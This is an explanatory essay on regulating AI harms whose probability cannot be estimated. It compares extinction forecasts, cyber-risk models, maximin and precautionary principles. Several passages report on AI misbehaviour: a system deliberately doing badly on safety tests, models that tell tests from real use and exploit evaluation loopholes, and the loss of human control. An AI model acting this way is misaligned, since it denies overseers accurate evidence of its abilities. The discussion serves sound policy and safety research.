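# Alternatives to risk quantification for governing harms nobody can estimate in advance

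## Harms whose probability nobody can estimate

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, chemicals and medicines have to decide what to allow before anyone knows what will go wrong. Their standard method is risk quantification, which expresses a harm as a probability and a severity so that they can compare it with a limit or weigh it against benefits. This requires a probability that someone can defend, and some harms have none, because nothing like them has happened before or because nobody can list the ways they could happen.

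Nobody can estimate the probability of several of the harms that researchers fear from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), above all the loss of human control over an AI system. Lawmakers can instead use rules that don't depend on such an estimate. They can forbid some conduct outright because of what people owe one another, whatever the odds of harm. They can make a company prove its product safe before selling it, or allow the product's release in stages. They can allow only actions that someone can stop and undo. They can also leave people free to act and make them pay for any harm that follows, even if they took reasonable care. Governments have applied one or more of these rules to each of chemicals, food, medicines, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power, so there is experience to compare.

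### Probability times severity

A small example shows how the standard method works. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a toxic cloud, and a release would kill 20 people. The expected toll is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002 deaths a year. If the regulator's limit is 0.001, the plant fails. A second shut-off valve that cuts the chance of a release to 1 in 50,000 lowers the expected toll to 0.0004, and the plant passes. Over 30 years the valve prevents 0.048 expected deaths, so a government that values the prevention of one death at $10 million should require the valve if it costs less than $480,000.

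Now suppose that engineers disagree about the chance of a release, with estimates ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The expected toll then lies between 0.2 and 0.00002 deaths a year, a ten-thousandfold range. The limit falls within that range, so whoever chooses the estimate decides whether the expected toll exceeds the limit.

International safety standards use the same two quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards bodies follow when they write safety requirements, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. To apply this definition, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, looks for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each would be, and adds safeguards until the estimates fall to the accepted level.

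The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 aircraft years. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by waiting for crashes, so engineers estimate it from smaller events that they can observe.

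The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large use of this technique. Its analysts drew fault trees, which begin with a disaster such as core damage and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it. They also drew event trees, which begin with one fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branch as each safety system works or fails. If a reactor is in danger only when two independent pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in a thousand demands, the chance of danger is one in a million per demand. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take the study as an inspiration for AI but note that it requires analysts to be able to name the ways of failing in advance. That requirement is hard to meet for a language model, which works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide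 the error, and reaches its outputs by a process that is difficult to inspect.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases with measurable odds. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, such as the prospects of a new kind of business. People still form judgments about these situations, but have no frequency to check them against.

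Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, later added further categories by asking separately how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities. He calls the situation risk when people know both, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities, ambiguity when they dispute which outcomes matter or how to describe them, and ignorance when they know neither the probabilities nor the full list of outcomes. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, no analyst could have estimated the probability of damage to the ozone layer, because chemists did not propose the mechanism until 1974. Policy writers often use "deep uncertainty" for any situation in which people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, and sometimes the possible outcomes.

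Some statisticians reject the distinction between harms whose probability can be estimated and harms whose probability cannot. In the tradition of Leonard Savage, a probability is a person's degree of confidence, as shown by the bets that person would take. Anyone can have a degree of confidence about anything, so on this view no harm is strictly beyond estimation. But a regulator who relies on a personal degree of confidence must justify a public restriction to people who do not share that confidence. The argument about AI is largely about whether regulators can do this.

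### The dispute over AI extinction forecasts

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the people the policy burdens, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They see three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic (induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and personal judgment) and argue that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

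Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to base a prediction on. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. Choosing the class always involves some intuition, and for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no information about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

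A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, even though no one has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy and extrapolate to sizes that nobody has recorded. This works because the system is purely physical. Comparable attempts for AI rely on assumptions, for instance that a machine with general intelligence would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were right, it would not show whether people could control the machine.

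That leaves judgment. The most elaborate exercise of this sort, in Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Over several months AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, gave estimates and tried to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report these results for the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100:

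| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. Within the expert group, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower one. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written reasons included hardly any quantitative models.

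Forecasters' records on everyday events cannot show whether to trust the one who puts the probability of extinction at 1% or the one who puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G is equally well informed but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of every rarer event, sometimes enormously. If the two forecast different sets of events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an examiner would have to score on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, before F came out ahead with 95% confidence. With a world population of eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, the same ten-thousandfold gap that made the chemical plant impossible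 to judge.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They object to basing public policy on such forecasts, but not to making them as research or using them to help with private decisions.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor, disputes both the premise and the conclusion in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson replies that the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large part of existing law if governments took it seriously. Tokson also argues that extinction by AI may have no precedent as a whole, but that each of its components does: people develop AI more capable than themselves, that AI pursues goals at odds with human interests, and it displaces humanity as more capable species have displaced others. The precedents for the first component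 include game-playing programs that beat every human. Those for the second include a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted the data instead. For the third, Tokson cites the rate at which other species have died out since humans came to dominate ecosystems, which is 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. On this argument, a forecaster can estimate the probability of each component and multiply them.

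The multiplication is sound as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier components have happened, but it does little to narrow the range. If one forecaster puts the three components at 80%, 60% and 40%, and another puts them at 20%, 10% and 2%, the products are 19% and 0.04%. The forecasters differ by factors of 4, 6 and 20 on the components, and by a factor of 480 on the product. Splitting the question shows where they disagree, which here is mostly over the last component, but it does not produce a figure that a regulator could compare with a limit. Tokson's own evidence supports this, since it includes a survey in which, on Tokson's reading, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, while the tournament's expert median was 3%.

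Tokson's other argument does not depend on a probability estimate. Governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification when they could only guess at the size of the danger, and the lack of an estimate is no more a reason to permit something than to forbid it. Tokson would regulate by maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the forecasts do not apply to this rule, whether or not it is the right one.

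Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI development. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in forecasts from March 2025. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

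Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

These results give some reason to discount the superforecasters' low extinction figures, to the extent that those figures depended on expecting slow progress, but they help much less with the rest of the question. Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year, but getting them right does not show that a forecaster can predict whether people would keep control of a system far more capable than any tested.

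### What a single probability hides

Part of the disagreement may come from the form of the answer. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. The problem is to give the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

If you can see three sides of a six-sided die and only one of them has a star, you can describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways. The first counts only the evidence in favour. You know of one star among six sides, so you can be 1/6 confident that a star will come up. Lohn calls this number Belief. The second starts from the evidence against. Two sides have no star, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The third assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which gives a probability of 1/3. All three are correct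 answers to slightly different questions, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance. If you looked at the hidden sides, the three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first entry, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Ignoring the third entry and dividing the first by the sum of the first two gives a single probability, which for the die is again 1/3.

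The notation shows how much evidence lies behind a forecast, which a single probability leaves out. Lohn takes the 25% chance of extinction by 2100 given by a group of people concerned about AI; a group of sceptics in the same study gave 0.1%. The 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who has weighed full evidence and found three quarters of it reassuring, or equally for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who has almost no evidence and finds a quarter of that little alarming. The Plausibility of extinction is 0.25 for the first person and 0.997 for the second. A government might accept or refuse the gamble based on the first person's forecast, but with the second person's it would do better to look for evidence.

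A law's effect also depends on which of the numbers it uses. Suppose a rule bans any die with more than an even chance of a star. If the ban applies once Belief passes one half, this die is legal, since its Belief is only 1/6. If the ban applies until Plausibility falls below one half, the die is illegal, since its Plausibility is 4/6. The choice of number therefore determines whether people who fear stars must find more of them to get the die banned, or the owner must show more blank sides to get it allowed.

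Lohn's mathematics comes from evidence theory, which has its own trouble when sources conflict. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one suspect, and a witness who is 75% reliable accuses another. Only one person did it, so the witnesses cannot both be right. There is a 0.20 chance (0.8 × 0.25) that only the first witness is reliable, a 0.15 chance (0.2 × 0.75) that only the second is, and a 0.05 chance (0.2 × 0.25) that neither is. The remaining 0.60 is assigned to the impossible case in which both are reliable. The standard rule, devised by the statistician Arthur Dempster, discards that case and rescales the others, so Belief in the first suspect's guilt becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or one half.

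The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which the rule makes an unlikely diagnosis certain. One doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. AI experts disagree almost as sharply as these doctors, and a figure pooled from their estimates would need the same caution. The questions that Lohn would have policymakers add are safer: how strong is the evidence that a harm will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not?

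Lohn holds that uncertainty about existential risks from AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and will for some time. Even precise measurements can leave much unknown. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but that figure doesn't show how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

### Numbers for cyberattack, and none for loss of control

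Not every AI harm is equally obscure. In December 2025 a team led by the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating what AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Crossing types of attacker, target and method of attack gives 560 combinations, from which the modellers keep a small representative set.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success breaks down further into the stages of an attack.
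3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers have little or no help from AI, using incident reports and case studies.
4. Pick measurable signs of AI ability, in practice scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a given test task were the hardest that a model could solve.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values repeatedly from the ranges that the experts gave, to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

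Because the four factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the total. In an invented example, 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, so expected losses are $10 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 120 gangs, six attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, expected losses rise to about $26 million, or 2.6 times as much, although no factor has risen by more than half.

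Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Expected losses were higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of them, and rose most in phishing by amateurs. They were lower in espionage by the most capable states and in ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators thought AI tools would hinder the attackers.

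Most of those estimators were simulated by a language model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Where the human and simulated estimates overlap, they match closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the increase in total risk that the humans expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. Murray and colleagues published the exact numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, but recommend against using them for decisions at this stage.

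In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many AI companies base their thresholds for dangerous hacking ability on test scores alone, with little evidence linking a score to actual harm. They propose networks of linked probabilities that would combine test scores with evidence about attackers and defences, and would change as new evidence came in.

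Despite these difficulties, the risk of cyberattack is easier to estimate than the risk of loss of control over AI. Lohn counts intrusions among the harms that statistics can handle because they are common enough. Analysts also share a public catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, from which they can take the stages of a model. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, and of no historical cases from which to build one. The SaferAI method also measures how much AI adds to an existing level of harm, but loss of control over AI has no such baseline because it cannot happen without AI.

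People can also check a cyber estimate against actual losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers of catastrophe cannot do this, because validating a model requires the very outcomes it is meant to prevent. When the danger comes from the AI system itself, the system might also deliberately do badly on the tests used in the risk model, which would make every estimate based on those tests too low.

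Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect their method to extend to loss of control, because there too one can identify an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The method does seem useful for drawing up scenarios, but it is less clear that it can put numbers on them or cover enough of the paths to harm. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers can include only some of those paths. If the lower bound is above the limit, a regulator can conclude that the system is too dangerous, but a bound below the limit does not show that the system is safe enough to permit.

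### Four questions to ask of any rule

A rule for harms of this kind has to work while the estimate is missing, and four questions help to tell whether it does.

A limit on expected deaths applies when someone's estimate crosses it, so without an estimate it may never apply. Other rules are triggered by something officials can observe, such as an application to sell a product, a test result or an injury.

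As the die example shows, the same evidence can lead to something being permitted or forbidden, depending on which side has the burden of proof. Gathering evidence costs money, and often only the company that makes a product can do it.

Every rule that sets a risk limit determines what happens to activities whose risk is unknown, even if its drafters never wrote this down. A law that bans activities proven to exceed the limit allows them, while a law that permits only activities proven to fall below the limit prohibits them.

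Risk quantification fails when analysts overlook a path to harm or when officials treat a guess as a measurement. A duty to pay compensation fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets. A requirement that an action be reversible fails when the thing released can copy itself or when strangers can copy it.

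## How to decide without probabilities

A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a harm may still know enough about what is at stake to make a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but the regulation is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method, called breakeven analysis, stops working when the range includes both large gains and large losses, as it does for a technology that might cure diseases or kill a great many people. For such cases, decision theorists have devised rules that use only the possible outcomes.

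### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of a new technology. Release brings a gain of 10 if the technology is benign and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. Holding it back brings 0 in either case.

| | Benign | Harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin picks the option with the better worst outcome. The worst outcome is −100 if the government releases the technology and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smaller, where regret is the best result the government could have had in that state of the world minus the result it got. Releasing a harmful technology has a regret of 100 and holding back a benign one has a regret of 10, so the government again holds back.

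If the government knew the probability of harm, *p*, it could calculate the expected value of release as 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* were one in a million, release would clearly have the higher expected value, but a government following maximin or minimax regret would still hold back, because neither rule uses *p*.

The two rules can also disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and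 −12 without it, so maximin favors doing nothing. But doing nothing has a regret of 7 if treatment would have worked, while treatment never has a regret above 5, so minimax regret favors treatment. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice because it avoids the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that caution gives up.

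### Weak and strong precaution

Laws and treaties more often contain a precautionary principle than a formal decision rule. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version, since it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring action. In the decision shown in the table, it would stop a minister from opposing restrictions merely because no one had proved the technology harmful. The minister could still argue that giving up a gain of 10 was not cost-effective.

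About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that those who propose the activity should bear the burden of proof. Under this version, the government holds a technology back until its developer shows that it is harmless.

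Sunstein has dismissed weak versions of the precautionary principle as trivial, arguing that everyone already accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because opponents of regulation have often relied on the lack of conclusive proof, and regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos for that reason until it was too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel reads the weak principle as a limit on how governments decide. If a method leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, as cost-benefit analysis can, they should use a different one. That is a real constraint for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, but it leaves open which method to use.

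### When holding back is dangerous too

In the table above, the largest loss from caution is 10. The table omits a third possibility, in which the technology is benign and would prevent a disaster, such as a pandemic, that will otherwise happen.

| | Benign | Harmful | Needed | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 110 |

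The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin does not favour either option, while minimax regret narrowly favours release. Both results can change with differences in loss too small for anyone to measure in a catastrophe. Maximin favours holding the technology back if the loss from the preventable disaster is 99, but releasing it if the loss is 101. Minimax regret switches at 90, so the two rules conflict when the loss is 95.

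Release and holding back both threaten human health, so the Wingspread version of the principle forbids both if both count as activities. The Rio version does not determine which to choose.

The third column had this effect regardless of how likely it was. Anyone can add a column for an imagined disaster that the technology would prevent, and an opponent can then add one for a worse harm from release. A rule that ignores probability therefore needs some other test of which outcomes belong in the table.

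### The argument for maximin

Defenders of maximin do not recommend it for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in a theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, turned Rawls's circumstances into a precautionary principle and added the missing test. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
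2. The decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the outcome that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the decision-makers cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.
5. So the decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, risking being shot for an extra $50 seems foolhardy. Sunstein points out that the first gamble might be better if the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million. The example also depends on the sums being small, since a sensible person might take the first gamble if it offered a cure for a fatal illness.

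According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be realistic, though they disagree about much else. This is hard to judge without probabilities because, as Sunstein observes, people who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have already made some judgment of its likelihood. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking instead whether there are scientific reasons to take the threat seriously, such as a coherent explanation of how it would happen or a similar precedent. A regulator can ask for these reasons without asking for a number. Tokson's precedents for loss of control, such as AI systems that defeated their designers' purposes, are more useful as evidence of this kind than as a basis for multiplying probabilities.

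Tokson considers AI a prime case for maximin and thinks regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. Tokson cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. But Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impeded were likely to outweigh the harms, a comparison that strict maximin does not allow.

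The concession points to the weakest premise of Gardiner's argument when it is applied to AI, that there is little to gain by taking the risk. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But how much is lost depends on the measure. Requiring tests before a model is released would sacrifice little, while a permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice whatever good the technology would have done. Gardiner's argument therefore gives much stronger support to precautions that sacrifice few benefits than to those that sacrifice many.

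Some critics reply that the rule is then trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Jonathan Aldred offers a way to extend it to costly measures: decision-makers "care little" for gains when the bad outcome is so terrible that no gain could make up for it. Someone who sees human extinction this way could accept a very expensive precaution, but would need to persuade people who put a price on every risk.

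*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. A new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it to avoid the loss, which is absurd if the country can easily bear $10 million. A society that followed the rule while facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also spend everything on preventing one, and have nothing left for lesser disasters it knew were likely. In the later article, Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up to avoid it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would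 be imprudent, and gives AI as one example.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against maximin in a review of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death and the worst outcome of the New York job is boredom, so maximin requires the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago. Someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi objects that it is irrational to base a choice entirely on a very unlikely event, however small its probability.

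Gardiner's version of the rule does not apply to the example, because two of its premises are false. Airlines' safety records provide a probability, and the better job is a large gain. Harsanyi had anticipated this sort of defence. He agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but wrote that it does so only when maximising expected utility would give equally good results, or nearly so. Greg Bognar later made a similar point against Gardiner. He argued that if we treat all the outcomes as equally probable and choose the option with the highest expected utility, we don't need a special precautionary rule.

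For the first table this gives the expected answer, since release at even odds has an average value of −45. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If the analyst splits "benign" into 19 different outcomes and leaves "harmful" as a single entry, each of the 20 entries gets a probability of 5%, and the average value of release rises to 4.5 even though the technology hasn't changed. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal probabilities essentially arbitrary, and Hansson warns against treating every uncertain situation as if it were a casino game with known odds.

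Other economists objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities that nobody has. The objection is stronger when analysts know a range for the probability. If they could show that the chance of a catastrophe was between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still require eliminating it at almost any price.

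A regulator who has a rough estimate can be cautious without going that far. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes giving extra weight to worse outcomes while still counting the better ones. The method starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. For release in the first table, the worst outcome is −100 and the improvement is 110, with a probability of 1 − *p*. A cautious decision-maker might square this probability, making the value of release −100 + 110(1 − *p*)². Release is then worthwhile only if *p* is below about 4.7%, compared with 9% under ordinary expected value.

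Buchak argues that governments usually do not know how much risk the people affected would accept, and should give bad outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. Kolt, a legal scholar, similarly recommends giving worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analyses of AI regulation. Unlike maximin, this approach accounts for the drawbacks of precaution, but it cannot help a regulator who has no defensible value for the probability *p*.

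### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein thinks regulators normally face the problem in the second table. He argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that "risks are on all sides of social situations", so a government that took precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. Banning a food additive may lead manufacturers to use a worse one, and refusing to approve a medicine leaves patients with the disease.

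Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, replies that the objection tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that regulating and not regulating are about equally dangerous. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and the historical record suggests that the dangers are usually unequal. Steel examined cases that critics had presented as excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. When they had, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real hazards had often led to serious and lasting harm.

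Steel also requires a precautionary principle to be consistent, meaning it must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If it forbids both options, the regulator raises the standard of evidence just far enough to remove the contradiction. In the second table, this means asking which column has better evidence, "harmful" or "needed". The procedure works when the evidence for one column is much stronger, but people disagree about whether that is true for AI.

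The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that holding back is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent AI might cure. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless its launch kills everyone at once. If the probability of that is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

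Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The model also counts only people already alive, and Bostrom advises readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers. When the paper allows for delay, it often recommends waiting for safety research to reduce the risk, typically for less than ten years.

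Maximin cannot settle whose worst outcome counts, and Bostrom's argument produces a tie only from some points of view. An individual may die early on either path, so the two paths tie. For humanity as a whole, extinction is worse than continuing to live and die as people do now, so maximin still favours holding back.

### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that even consistent precaution could make people less safe. His *Searching for Safety* contrasts preventing harm in advance with resilience, the ability to learn from errors and recover in better shape. In a resilient society, many people try new things on a small scale. Some of them are harmed, and everyone else learns about the hazard before committing to a response. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, explains that centralised safety rules block this process because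 they prevent the small failures that people learn from.

Prevention can also have hidden drawbacks. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might bring in a substitute that people knew much less about. Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that the accident did not refute this outlook, because accidents show that risk is part of life.

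Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies similar reasoning to generative AI. Because these systems are complex and changeable, and are used in complex societies, nobody can list all the harms in advance. Risk management cannot prevent a harm that nobody foresaw, and some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell would write rules for particular uses rather than for AI in general, and would rely on insurance and other ways to redress harm after it happens. Because extinction forecasts are weak, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better protection against hacking would be one such policy, since it is useful whether or not the attackers have AI.

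Trial and error works only if people notice the error, identify its cause, and have time to correct it before it spreads. Above all, enough of them must survive to use what they have learned.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons alone were about 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The designers could correct their calculations afterwards because the damage was limited, but nobody could have corrected a mistake about whether the bomb would destroy the world.

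Past survival is little reassurance about errors that nobody survives. Suppose each of 50 trials has a 2% chance of such an error. The chance of surviving all 50 is about 36%. But anyone still alive after 49 trials will have seen only successes, with no fatal error to learn from.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement over AI is partly about which harms it should prevent. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice, or a lending program that treats some applicants unfairly, does damage that people can discover and correct. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that its operators could not shut down might leave no chance to recover. For these harms, resilience can at most supplement prevention, for instance by limiting how far the first error spreads.

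Smaller errors could still provide a warning if people see them, but people may miss them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In their report, Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

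Statisticians face a similar choice between false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (missed dangers). With a given amount of evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Scientists mostly guard against false positives, because a false finding can mislead later research. A regulator may have reason to guard more against false negatives. In the first table, a false alarm is a loss of 10 and a missed danger is a loss of 100, so the government could hold back nine benign technologies for every harmful one it stopped and still lose less than if it had allowed all ten.

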